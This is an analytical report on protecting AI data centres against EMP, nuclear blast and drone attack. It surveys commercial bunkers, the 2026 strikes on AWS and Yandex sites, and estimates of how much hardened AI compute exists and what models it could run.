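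The tests on computers are the oldest, and the most recent tests are on relays, which are tougher than computers. In a review for the Department of Energy, Idaho National Laboratory also found many sources lacking because the tests were so old. None of the results above covers an AI accelerator or a recent server's power supply. The Commission's servers date from 2008 or earlier, and in 2020 EPRI still listed electricity users' equipment as future work.

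It is hard to say whether a modern server would do better or worse than those early machines. Its chips run at lower voltages and could fail at smaller surges, but the pulse must first get through the power supply, the network card and the metal case. Testing a few complete AI racks with their normal cables attached would be more informative than further argument about relays.

### How the two sides answered each other

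The fullest reply to EPRI is the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019). The Task Force, which has links to the US Air Force, had more than 360 members from the military, government, universities and industry. It welcomed EPRI's relay tests but objected to the conclusions.

Its first complaint was that EPRI's relays had failed at 15 to 80 kV, while tests for the Commission had found upset and some damage at 3 to 5 kV. EPRI had not named the models it tested, so nobody could tell which results better represented the million or more relays in use. The difference matters less for the most exposed equipment, because the Commission calculated that E1 could induce more than 20 kV on long substation cables, enough to cause some failures even by EPRI's figures.

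The Task Force also objected that EPRI had modelled a burst at 200 km. A burst at 75 km would produce the strongest E1, and the choice of 200 km lowered the peak by about 65%. By the Commission's crude rule of thumb, doubling the field causes about ten times as much damage, so damage grows roughly as:

damage ∝ E^3.3

Cutting the field to 35% of its peak would then reduce the damage about thirtyfold. EPRI's own estimates rise more slowly with field strength. If its two scenarios used peaks of 25 and 50 kV per metre, as its later work did, doubling the field only tripled the share of affected terminals, from 5% to 15%.

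There are two answers to the complaint about height. First, if the stronger scenario did use 50 kV per metre, it already covered the peak field that the Task Force wanted. Second, a burst at 75 km affects less than two-fifths of the area that a burst at 200 km does, because its horizon is about 980 km away rather than 1,600 km. An attacker with one weapon therefore has to choose between a stronger peak field and a wider area. The Task Force replied that an attacker might use several weapons, which EPRI had not considered.

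For E3, EPRI used a peak of about 35 volts per kilometre from a model by Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Task Force preferred the Commission's figure of 85 volts per kilometre, which is based on measurements from the Soviet tests of 1962. This is the Task Force's strongest objection, because EPRI's finding that few transformers would overheat depends partly on the lower figure.

The Task Force also considered EPRI's blackout forecast too optimistic. EPRI expected the eastern US grid to lose about 28,000 megawatts of load, but the blackout of August 2003 cut off more than 70,000 after a few power lines touched trees. This is good evidence that an EMP could cause a larger blackout than EPRI predicted, but not that it would last for months. Most customers in 2003 had power again within a few days because little equipment was damaged.

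EPRI does not appear to have published a point-by-point answer. Its later projects at 19 substations address some of the criticism by using threat levels of 25 and 50 kV per metre and modelling all the cables in a substation. EPRI also began research on telecommunications and on the controls of generators used to restart the grid.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Utilities fund EPRI and might have to pay for the protection. Many of the Commission's scientists have spent their careers on EMP, and some work for companies that specialise in it. The government's civilian guidelines were written mainly by two of these scientists, Baker and William Radasky, so the guidelines do not independently support the Commission's view.

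### What would change the outcome in a data centre

Cable length probably matters most. The Commission calculated that E1 would drive roughly 100 amperes through a 25-foot Ethernet cable and roughly 700 through a 200-foot (61-metre) one. Its tests had already produced faults at currents near 100 amperes.

An EMP induces no current in optical fibre without metal parts. AI data centres use fibre for most links between racks, and the copper cables that connect accelerators within a rack are usually only a metre or two long. Their data links should therefore fare better than those in the offices the Commission had in mind. But electricity still reaches the data centres through long copper conductors, and copper cables often connect the sensors and controls for cooling and power.

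A steel building can weaken the pulse before it reaches those cables. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, reported that a building with metal on all six sides gave relays adequate protection. In the National Coordinating Center's computer model of equipment on 100-foot Ethernet cables, 10 dB of shielding reduced the damage, 20 dB limited it to a small area, and 30 dB prevented it. These results roughly match the Commission's currents. Shielding of 20 dB would reduce 700 amperes to 70, below the level at which the tests found faults, and 30 dB would reduce it to 22. The shielding that an ordinary steel-clad hall provides can be known only by measuring it.

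Surge protectors can stop much of the pulse that arrives by cable, but those made for lightning may react too slowly to E1, which rises in nanoseconds. Their position matters too. Rooney and colleagues put theirs at the bottom of the rack, away from the relays, so that the incoming wires could not pass the pulse on to the protected wires.

In most data centres, the backup batteries are part of an uninterruptible power supply. The "double-conversion" type turns the incoming alternating current into direct current and back again, so the servers are not directly connected to the grid. However, the surge would reach the power supply's own electronics first.

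Unplugging a device protects it better than switching it off, because a switched-off server still has cables that collect the pulse. Switching off still helps somewhat, because current from the power supply can add to the damage. When the Commission tested insulators on live power lines, the pulse created an arc, and the line's own current then flowed through the arc and destroyed some of the insulators. Operators could keep spare servers unplugged, but they could not unplug a working data centre in the few minutes' warning they might get.

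Upset would be a nuisance for servers but a more serious problem for the systems that cool and power them. A cooling controller that gives false readings could shut down a hall that was working normally. Upset can also cause physical damage. In the late 1980s, a radar near the Dutch port of Den Helder interfered with the controls of a gas pipeline and made a valve open and close repeatedly, until the pipeline burst and the gas exploded.

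A simple calculation shows why the shared systems matter so much. If each device fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the chance that all n devices keep working is:

P(all work) = (1 − p)^n

If 5% of devices failed, a hall with 1,000 racks would lose about 50 of them and could run AI models on the other 950. But if the hall also depended on 20 controllers, all of which had to work, the chance that it kept running without repairs would be only 36%. The 5% is illustrative, and real failures would not be independent, because identical controllers with similar cables might all survive or all fail. Even so, an owner with a small budget would do better to protect the controls and store spares for them than to shield every server.

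### The four civilian protection levels

The National Coordinating Center, part of the Department of Homeland Security, divides civilian protection into four levels, based on how long an organisation can tolerate being out of action. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | Acceptable interruption | Main protection for electronics | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer outages | Spares unplugged and wrapped in foil or stored in metal containers; at least lightning-rated surge protectors | EMP-protected backup or a source not connected to the grid, with one week of fuel |
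| 2 | Hours | EMP-rated surge protectors, metal-free fibre or shielded cables, high-quality uninterruptible power supplies | Backup protected from surges through the grid |
| 3 | Minutes | Shielded racks, rooms or buildings, with at least 30 dB through 10 gigahertz; regular checks | 30 days of EMP-protected power or fuel |
| 4 | Seconds | Military standards, with at least 80 dB through 10 gigahertz; testing to military guidelines | At least 30 days of power and fuel protected to military standards, plus an alternative source |

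A shield of 30 dB lets through about 3% of the field, which would reduce 50 kV per metre to about 1.6 kV per metre. The National Coordinating Center recommends protection up to 10 gigahertz because its guidelines also cover radio-frequency weapons, which can use higher frequencies than a HEMP. The public 1998 military standard stops at 1 gigahertz, and the 117 mm air-filled tubes it allows would carry a 10-gigahertz wave through the shield. The tubes would have to be less than about 17 mm across to block that wave.

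The fuel requirement may be harder to meet than the shielding. The Commission found that telecommunications sites typically had enough backup power for 4 to 72 hours. To run for 30 days, a 100-megawatt AI hall burning about 20 tonnes of diesel an hour would need about 14,400 tonnes, or 17 million litres. A shielded room with 11 racks and a 1.5-megawatt generator would need about 216 tonnes, also for 30 days. That would be ample for a blackout like the one in 2003, but not for the months-long outages the Commission feared.

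The guidelines put the cost of Level 3 at far less than 1% of the whole system's for many sites, but they give no breakdown, and an AI hall is an unusual case because of its need for cooling and fuel. Level 2 would be a reasonable minimum for a data centre that can tolerate a few hours' interruption, especially if the owner keeps protected spares. Level 3 makes more sense for a smaller group of machines that has to keep working.

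### What US policy requires of private operators

Executive Order 13865, which President Trump signed on 26 March 2019, told federal agencies to address the vulnerability of critical infrastructure to EMP. It did not require private companies to protect their buildings, and the National Coordinating Center's levels are only advice. In 2020 Rooney and colleagues wrote that the United States had no national mandate to harden the power grid and that they did not expect the whole grid to be hardened in the foreseeable future.

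Part of the reason is money. According to the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, utilities in many states could charge their customers for protecting transmission equipment, but owners of large transformers and generators in competitive markets mostly could not. A data centre company would likewise have to pay for its own protection, and few customers ask for it.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid, set up a task force to consider EPRI's study and the executive order, according to NERC's *EMP Task Force*. NERC already required grid companies to assess the effects of solar storms, which resemble E3, but that rule does not cover E1 or data centres. Private operators probably still had no general federal duty to protect data centres against HEMP in 2026, but this is an inference from the legal position in 2019 and 2020,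 which later rules may have changed.

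## Commercial bunkers, unprotected AI data centres and the strikes of 2026

Private operators protect computers against nuclear effects only when a customer will pay for it, and few will. A small industry nevertheless rents out space in old mines, caves and military bunkers. Companies in this industry often hint at nuclear protection in their advertising but usually publish little evidence for it.

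### A shielded room in Pennsylvania and a mine at Boyers

The clearest commercial example of EMP protection is a very small data centre. In June 2014 EMP GRID Services (2014) announced that it had completed the 2,000-square-foot (190-square-metre) facility in north-west Pennsylvania for a large insurance company. The room is 255 feet (78 metres) underground and has 200 kilowatts of power, enough for two 100-kilowatt racks of the kind used in current AI data centres. EMP GRID Services says the room follows MIL-STD-188-125, the military EMP standard, and calls it "tested" and "certified".

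The announcement names no testing laboratory or certifying body and gives no measurements. Network Computing's *Beware The Electro-Magnetic Data Center Threat* adds that the owner had not disclosed the building materials. A certificate is useful evidence if it names the standard, tester and date, but a full test report is better because it gives readings at each door, pipe and cable. Under the military standard's seven-year limit, even a perfect result from 2014 would have expired in 2021. The room may work well, but the public evidence is not enough to place it in the EMP-tested grade.

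In the same announcement, Michael Caruso of the shielding manufacturer ETS-Lindgren said that people had wrongly assumed that being underground protected a facility from EMP. His company had a commercial interest in saying so, but he was right, because every working data centre has cables to the surface, which can carry the pulse inside.

Iron Mountain, a records storage company, runs a much larger site at Boyers, also in Pennsylvania. The company's *W. Pennsylvania data center (WPA-1)* describes 330,000 square feet (31,000 square metres) of data centre space 220 feet (67 metres) down in a former limestone mine, with 15.5 megawatts of power. Its *Western Pennsylvania Data Center* advertises "unbeatable protection from natural and man-made disasters".

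*Iron Mountain Data Centers*, a directory listing, shows that the Boyers site has certificates for information security (ISO 27001), business continuity (ISO 22301) and payment card data (PCI DSS), as well as several approvals for government work. Auditors check such things as access rules, records and recovery plans. None of the certificates involves measuring a shield or calculating the effect of a blast, so the site's only demonstrated protection is that it is underground.

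### Shelters and mountains in Europe and China

Pionen, in Stockholm, is probably the best-known commercial bunker. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof opened it in 2008 in a former civil defence shelter, under about 30 metres of granite. Its backup generators produce roughly 1.5 megawatts. The shelter was designed to protect people from bombing, but Bahnhof has not published an EMP test, so Pionen qualifies only for the conventional-attack grade.

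Several Swiss companies rent out space in former military bunkers in the Alps, and some advertise protection against EMP. The Swiss army may have designed some of these bunkers to withstand nuclear blast, but a new owner who cuts openings for power, fibre and cooling can undo that protection. The Swiss government also has its own protected data centres. Its plans provided for two highly protected military centres and a less protected one at Frauenfeld for both military and civil use. It has published little about their power and no test results.

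ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions three other sites: a former Soviet military bunker at Korolyov, near Moscow, that houses a cloud provider; a cloud site 50 metres underground in Israel, which Oracle announced plans for in 2021; and a former NATO bunker at Traben-Trarbach, Germany, whose operators ran a data centre for illegal businesses.

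Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a disused olivine mine, has the most cooling capacity of these sites. According to an article republished by the business news site BeBeez, one level has 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 megawatts each, or 90 megawatts in total. The mine also houses Olivia, which HPE (2025), its manufacturer, calls Norway's most powerful supercomputer. Sigma2's *Norway's most powerful supercomputer has arrived in Nordfjordeid* places Olivia 60 metres underground and 700 metres inside the mountain.

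Olivia has 304 Nvidia Grace Hopper accelerators, according to *A New Era for Research and Artificial Intelligence in Norway*, published by its owner, Sigma2. At up to a kilowatt each, these would draw about 0.3 megawatts, so even with its ordinary processors Olivia probably uses only about 1% of the cooling on that level. The operator advertises renewable energy and efficient cooling, but no EMP or blast test of the site is known. Lefdal, too, is therefore underground but not known to be hardened, although its 60 metres of rock would stop a drone.

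Tencent's site in Guizhou, in south-west China, is partly inside a hill. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) gives it a capacity of 300,000 servers, one-sixth of them in tunnels. At an assumed 300 to 500 watts each, those 50,000 servers would draw 15 to 25 megawatts. Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* says the site was "reportedly" designed to the highest standards of civil air defence.

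The claim supports no more than the grade for protection against conventional attack. It could mean protection against nuclear blast, since China's code for civil shelters has a class for that, but the report does not name a class, and its footage showed five entrances about 15 metres high, which would need enormous blast doors.

| Site | Power | Grade on public evidence | Published EMP or blast test |
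|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded room, Pennsylvania | 0.2 MW | EMP-tested by the builder's claim only | None known; "certified" without readings |
| Boyers, Pennsylvania | 15.5 MW | Merely underground | None known |
| Pionen, Stockholm | About 1.5 MW of backup power | Protected against conventional attack only | None known |
| Swiss commercial bunkers | Varies, often unpublished | Protected against conventional attack only, possibly better | None known |
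| Swiss government centres | Unpublished | Unclear; two have a high level of protection | None known |
| Lefdal, Norway | 90 MW of cooling on one level | Merely underground | None known |
| Tencent, Guizhou | Perhaps 15–25 MW in the tunnels | Protected against conventional attack only | None known |

### Why AI companies built above ground

Few of the large data centres for AI have even this much protection. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports rough estimates from Larry Hall, who owns the bunker company Survival Condo. He estimated that a new underground, nuclear-hardened data centre in the United States would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building above ground, and take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data centre. Hall sells bunkers, so he has a reason to present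 them as affordable and quick to build, and the real figures could be higher.

The cost of the structure alone doesn't explain why companies built above ground. At Hall's price, the 6,000-square-metre, 100-megawatt AI hall from the shielding example would cost about $130 million to build underground, $65 million more than above ground. The difference is less than 2% of the fully equipped data centre's $4 billion cost. If the generators, transformers and chillers also went underground and quadrupled the floor area, the extra cost would still be about 6 or 7% of that total.

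An estimate from the Russian consultancy iKS-Consulting may be compatible with Hall's, though it looks higher. It says a buried data centre costs 30 to 40% more than a surface one of the same capacity and reliability. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* gives the consultancy's figure for an ordinary site as 1.2 to 1.3 billion roubles per megawatt of computing. Hall counted only the shelter, without energy, cooling or servers, whereas the Russian estimate includes ventilation, waterproofing and fire protection. If the structure makes up a third of the cost of a site without servers, doubling the structure's price would raise the total by about 33%.

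The delay probably matters more. Accelerator manufacturers release faster chips every year or two, and an AI company that waits an extra year for a bunker loses a year of revenue and research. Expanding is also easier on the surface, where a company can add a hall beside a working one. Underground, it has to excavate near running machines or pay in advance for space it may not need.

Heat is the other large obstacle. *Iron Mountain Data Centers*, from the Better Buildings Solution Center, describes a cooling system at Boyers that draws on a 35-acre underground reservoir. Each metre of the reservoir's depth holds about 142,000 tonnes of water. Warming that much water by 10°C would absorb 15.5 megawatts of heat for more than four days, but 100 megawatts for only about 16 hours. The reservoir also loses heat to its surroundings, which helps the existing site much more than it would help a large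 AI hall. Lefdal avoids the problem by using cold water from a fjord, but few sites are near one.

Old underground sites also supply little power for their floor area. Boyers has about 500 watts per square metre, and the example AI hall needs more than 30 times as much. An AI company moving in would therefore have to replace much of the electrical and cooling equipment.

Owners also had little reason to expect an air attack. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost told Jones that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority". Operators had installed fences, vehicle barriers and blast-proof windows to guard against car bombs, intruders and smuggled explosives.

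### What the drones did to Amazon's data centres

That changed soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states with US bases. In March, drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A third drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it.

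Mint's *Decoded*, an overview of the attacks, reports that besides the blast damage, the strikes disrupted the electricity supply and set off fire suppression systems, whose water damaged more equipment. Because a data centre packs electronics, batteries, pipes and sprinklers closely together, a small warhead can cause a chain of failures well beyond the room it hits.

AWS designs its services to survive the loss of one availability zone, which consists of one or more data centres in the same region. Customers can keep copies in several zones, so a fire or power cut in one does not stop their work. This works if zones fail independently, but an attacker can deliberately hit several. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes the company's admission that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services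 are designed to withstand".

In September AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the three zones in the UAE. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions or could restore their data from copies. Some data existed only in the damaged sites, and Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that it is permanently lost.

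For an AI company, the equivalent of that data is a trained model's parameters. They need only modest storage, and keeping a copy in another country costs almost nothing compared with retraining the model. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that copying data to other regions is the cheapest protection. If the accelerators are lost, though, the copy can run only where suitable machines are available.

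### Russia and Ukraine, autumn 2026

Data centres became regular targets in Russia's war against Ukraine a few months later. From 23 September, Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. One of them, the hosting company MiroHost, lost its Kyiv site. Its president told Stokel-Walker that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia (*Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*).

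On 8 October, Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian drone attack had started a fire and completely shut down a data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. The site belongs to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, and held two of its three AI supercomputers. It is unclear whether the drones were targeting the data centre or the machine-tool factory whose former premises it occupies. Three days later, drones also shut down Yandex's site in the Vladimir region, which held the third supercomputer.

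Tom's Hardware guessed from the size of the Sasovo fire that the supercomputers were unlikely to have survived. Yandex later said that the equipment was undamaged and that it had moved all three machines to new sites. The company knows more than outside observers, but it has a reason to reassure customers and investors, and no outsider has confirmed its statement. If the statement is true, the accelerators were sturdier than the buildings, and Yandex lost weeks or months of use but kept chips that sanctions make hard to replace.

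Russia's government has since urged companies to put data centres underground. UA.News' *Russia plans to move its data centers underground due to Ukrainian attacks* describes recommendations that sort data centres into three classes by their importance to the state. For the most important class, the digital ministry suggests underground sites, stronger structures and electronic jamming. Walls should protect the cooling and power equipment, as well as the server rooms, from blast and debris.

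In early November the state-controlled operator Rostelecom was considering underground data centres with the mining company Norilsk Nickel. Rostelecom treats building underground as the third step, after making backup copies and spreading its services over distant sites. Experts cited by UA.News expect Russia to have 5 to 10 underground data centres of 5 to 10 megawatts each by 2031. Their combined capacity would be 25 to 100 megawatts, at most that of one large AI hall. UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged* reports that Ukraine already keeps some government data underground and some in foreign clouds.

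### The UAE campus, Microsoft and buried modules

The largest plan under review is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is leading construction of a 5-gigawatt AI campus with US partners. Reuters reported on 11 September 2026 that the government was reconsidering the design (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Four unnamed sources said the single 26-square-kilometre campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground.

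Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Two of the sources said facilities for the most sensitive data, such as military data, might be built inside mountains. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, would go ahead at its existing site with some modifications. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses US troops and which Iran has attacked.

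G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the project for security and resilience. Its reply is compatible with a redesign but does not confirm one, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision. Demand is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, had still not signed a lease.

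Dispersing the campus would make it harder to train large models, because the links between cities carry much less data than those inside a hall. The reported plan therefore better suits a country that mainly wants to run AI services than one that wants to train the largest models.

Mehdi Paryavi, the founder of a data-centre think tank, argues in TechCentral.ie's *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets* that Europe should concentrate its facilities in a few heavily defended zones rather than disperse them. Air defences can cover one zone more cheaply than dozens of scattered sites. But if the defences fail, the attacker gains more, and a concentrated zone would be a particularly poor choice against nuclear weapons.

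ServerNews reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the attacks would over time influence how companies design and build data centres, and that the effect might differ between regions. He also called for strict international rules to protect civilian infrastructure. ServerNews inferred that he meant hardened buildings, but he did not announce any, and some headlines made Microsoft's public position sound more specific than it was.

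Two US companies, Traysar and Armada, have proposed something closer to a military bunker. Traysar develops underground infrastructure for the armed forces and has a truck-mounted drilling platform called Terminus. Armada makes prefabricated data centres. According to ServerNews, the companies intend to explore burying Armada's modules as isolated AI sites that would keep working if surface infrastructure failed. They also want to explore linking several of these sites so that no important task depends on a single one.

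Armada's largest module, Orion, uses 10 megawatts and supports 2,880 GPUs, according to w.media's *Armada targets sovereign AI with 10 MW Orion debut*. Another module, Leviathan, uses 1.77 megawatts. The companies have not built a buried site or announced which module they would bury, how they would cool it or what tests it would have to pass. Cooling a 10-megawatt module would require equipment on the surface or a large supply of water, and an attacker could disable either.

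### Why protection against drones is not nuclear protection

Most of these responses would help little against a nuclear explosion. A long-range attack drone typically carries around 50 kg of explosive. A 1-megaton bomb has the energy of a billion kilograms, and it produces an overpressure of 2 psi at about 13 km. By the cube-root rule for blast, the drone's warhead produces the same pressure at:

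13 km × (50 / 1,000,000,000)^(1/3) ≈ 48 metres

A wall or an empty strip of land can therefore protect against a drone but not against a bomb that puts 500 square kilometres under the same pressure. The bomb's blast also lasts about 270 times as long, because duration follows the same rule. At 2 psi, the blast from a drone's warhead pushes for around a hundredth of a second, too briefly to move a heavy wall far. The bomb's blast pushes for several seconds, which is long enough to knock the wall down.

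The operators' other measures work only against aircraft and missiles. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres on reliability, suggested to Stokel-Walker that operators put screens around generators and ventilation equipment and use netting to make sites harder to see from the air. Neither would stop an electromagnetic pulse, and radars, cameras and jammers could make a site more vulnerable to one by adding outdoor antennas and cables.

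Dispersal also fails against EMP, because one weapon could expose every site in the planned network at once, including those in the mountains. A burst at a height of 80 km can affect everything within about 1,000 km of the point below it, and the UAE is only about 500 km across. The separate zones of a cloud region are much closer together and offer even less protection.

A buried control room would also protect its operators from fallout, and extra fuel and cooling would help during a long blackout. A company that was already burying a site to protect it from drones could add surge arresters, shielded doors and protected cable entries for far less than it would cost to retrofit them. None of these appears in the reported plans for the UAE and Russia.

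### Whether shielding against eavesdropping also stops EMP

AI companies may have another reason to install metal shields. Working computers emit faint radio signals, and a spy with a sensitive receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from them. Governments call both this problem and the measures against it TEMPEST. Security specialists have proposed such measures for AI data centres because a foreign state might want to steal a model. Stealing a model's parameters this way would be slow because they fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, but the signals could reveal an encryption key that unlocks them.

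A metal enclosure blocks signals equally well in both directions, so a room designed to contain its own emissions also shields its equipment from an outside field. A widely used specification from the US National Security Agency, NSA 94-106, requires 100 dB of shielding from 1 megahertz to 10 gigahertz. This is stricter than the 80 dB maximum in the 1998 EMP standard and covers higher frequencies. A room that met it would reduce a field of 50 kilovolts per metre to 0.5 volts per metre, provided that the pulse had no other way in.

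The two kinds of protection differ at the power cables. A filter installed for secrecy has to block signals of a tiny fraction of a volt. In an EMP test, the same filter would receive a pulse of 2,500 amperes, which could arc across its components and destroy it unless a surge arrester diverted most of the current first. An owner concerned only with secrecy also has no reason to shield the generators, pumps and cooling towers outside the room, which the computers need to keep running.

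Many sites would not need a full metal enclosure for secrecy. An owner can keep strangers too far away to read the signals its equipment emits, buy equipment that emits less, or line a room with foil. Keeping people at a distance does nothing against EMP, and foil helps only as much as its seams and cable entries allow.

A full metal enclosure built to prevent eavesdropping also provides one of the most expensive parts of EMP protection. The owner would still have to add the rest of what the military standard requires, such as surge arresters and pulse tests. It would be best to do this during construction, because any later change to the shield could let signals leak out to spies again.

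## How much hardened compute exists, what it could run and for how long

No public count of hardened compute appears to exist. The only way to estimate the total is to add up the electricity available at known sites, guess how much other sites have, and calculate how many AI chips all that electricity could power.

### Adding up the sites

Most of the electrical capacity in underground data centres is at sites with no known protection against a nuclear explosion. Four of these sites, Lefdal in Norway, Boyers in Pennsylvania, Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou and Pionen in Stockholm, have 122 to 132 megawatts (MW) of power or cooling between them. Only two of the sites covered so far have both a claim to nuclear protection and a published power figure: Cheyenne Mountain, with 10.5 MW of generators, and the shielded room in Pennsylvania, with 0.2 MW. Counting every advertised bunker would give a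 total more than twelve times as high as counting only those two.

The table gives a low and a high case for sites that may belong in the deep nuclear-hardened or EMP-tested grades.

| Site or group | Protection | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne Mountain | Blast, ground shock and EMP | 4 MW | 10.5 MW |
| Operations centre at Offutt | EMP | 1 MW | 10 MW |
| Raven Rock | Blast | 2 MW | 10 MW |
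| Shielded room, Pennsylvania | EMP, by the builder's claim | 0 | 0.2 MW |
| Other US and allied military sites | Mostly EMP | 5 MW | 100 MW |
| Russian and Chinese command sites | Presumably blast | 5 MW | 100 MW |
| Two Swiss government centres | Unclear | 0 | 20 MW |
| Total | | 17 MW | about 250 MW |

For Cheyenne Mountain, the low figure is the station's average power consumption in 2009 and the high figure is the output of all its generators. The high figure for Offutt assumes 120 watts per square metre across the whole headquarters, which is generous because the shield covers only part of it. Raven Rock's figures are guesses based on Cheyenne Mountain's.

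The last three groups are guesses too, and they make up 220 of the 250 MW. For the other US and allied sites, the low case is ten sites of 0.5 MW each and the high case is fifty sites of 2 MW each. The figures for Russia and China are based on the same assumptions. The EMP-tested sites total 10 to 120 MW and the deep nuclear-hardened sites 11 to 140 MW, with Cheyenne Mountain counted in both. The true values could lie outside these ranges.

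### From megawatts to accelerators

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centres, has a standard way of converting between power and chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the rest of the server and the network raise the power per accelerator to about 1.74 times the chip's own rating. Cooling and electrical losses then add 20% at the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere. Nvidia rates each accelerator in its GB200 racks at 1,200 watts, so at an ordinary operator's site the total is:

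1.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.4 ≈ 2.9 kW

Epoch AI separately estimates 3 kW per chip, multiplying the chip's power rating by 2.5 to cover everything at the site. At that rate, one megawatt supports about 330 of these accelerators. An old bunker with inefficient cooling would support fewer per megawatt.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips in H100-equivalents, defined as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A GB200 accelerator counts as about 2.5, so a megawatt supports roughly 840 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's actual ratio was close to this, at about 890 per megawatt. It had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

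If their owners removed everything else, the hardened sites could therefore power at most 5,700 accelerators in the low case and 83,000 in the high case. The sites exist for missile warning, communications and command, and most of their machines are presumably ordinary servers and workstations. No published inventory lists AI accelerators at any of them. If accelerators use between 1% and 10% of the power today, the sites hold roughly 60 to 8,000 of them.

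The world total is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Its list of publications, *Our latest work*, reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That suggests around 42 million would be running by the end of 2026.

Epoch's data on individual sites lead to a similar estimate. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. At the average number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt in the five largest, that amounts to about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch believes it has located 45% of the world's AI compute, so the world total would be about 38 million. This total is very uncertain, because the share located could be anywhere from 30% to 78%.

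| | H100-equivalents | Share of a world total of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened sites, low case, fully converted | 14,000 | 0.04% |
| Hardened sites, high case, fully converted | 210,000 | 0.5% |
| Accelerators in hardened sites now, upper guess | 21,000 | 0.05% |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 | 3.7% |

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, and nothing suggests that it has any protection against nuclear effects. It has seven times the computing power that all the hardened sites in the high case could hold together. The gap is widening, because the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch, while a bunker takes years to excavate.

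### What secrecy could hide

A government could afford to fill a secret bunker with accelerators. At Epoch's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, equipping all 250 MW of the high case would cost between $4 billion and $5 billion. The purchase might not show up in sales data, because Epoch's estimates of chip sales are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The 83,000 accelerators needed are 2.4% of the roughly 3.4 million that Nvidia had sold in its GB200 and GB300 racks by the end of 2025.

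Hiding the building is harder. Epoch finds data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. An underground hall can keep its generators under rock, but it still has to bring in electricity and release heat. Releasing hundreds of megawatts of heat would require either cooling towers or a large flow of warm water, which would show up in thermal images.

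Epoch says that data centres below 100 MW are hard to find, and that Amazon's standard buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. A military base also needs generators and power lines for other purposes. A few hidden sites of 10 to 50 MW are therefore quite possible, and they could double the high case, but a hardened equivalent of Colossus 2 is very unlikely.

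### What the hardened sites could run

A model's parameters need this much memory:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte (TB) of memory. Each accelerator in a GB200 rack has about 186 gigabytes (GB), so one server with eight of them has 1.49 TB and can run the model. At 3 kW per accelerator, the server needs 24 kW in total. Even the Pennsylvania room could power eight such servers.

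Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a suitable example. In May 2026 it was the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone may download) on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Its trillion parameters take up only 500 GB when stored at 4 bits each.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have been four months behind the leading closed ones since January 2026. A site that kept a current open model would therefore lose little capability at first, but its copy would not improve after the site lost outside contact.

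The server can hold many conversations at once because they all share one copy of the parameters. Each conversation also needs its own memory for the text so far. For Kimi K2.6, this is about 280 MB per 8,000 tokens, or 4.5 GB at 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. The server has about 990 GB left after loading the 4-bit parameters, enough for some 220 conversations of that length.

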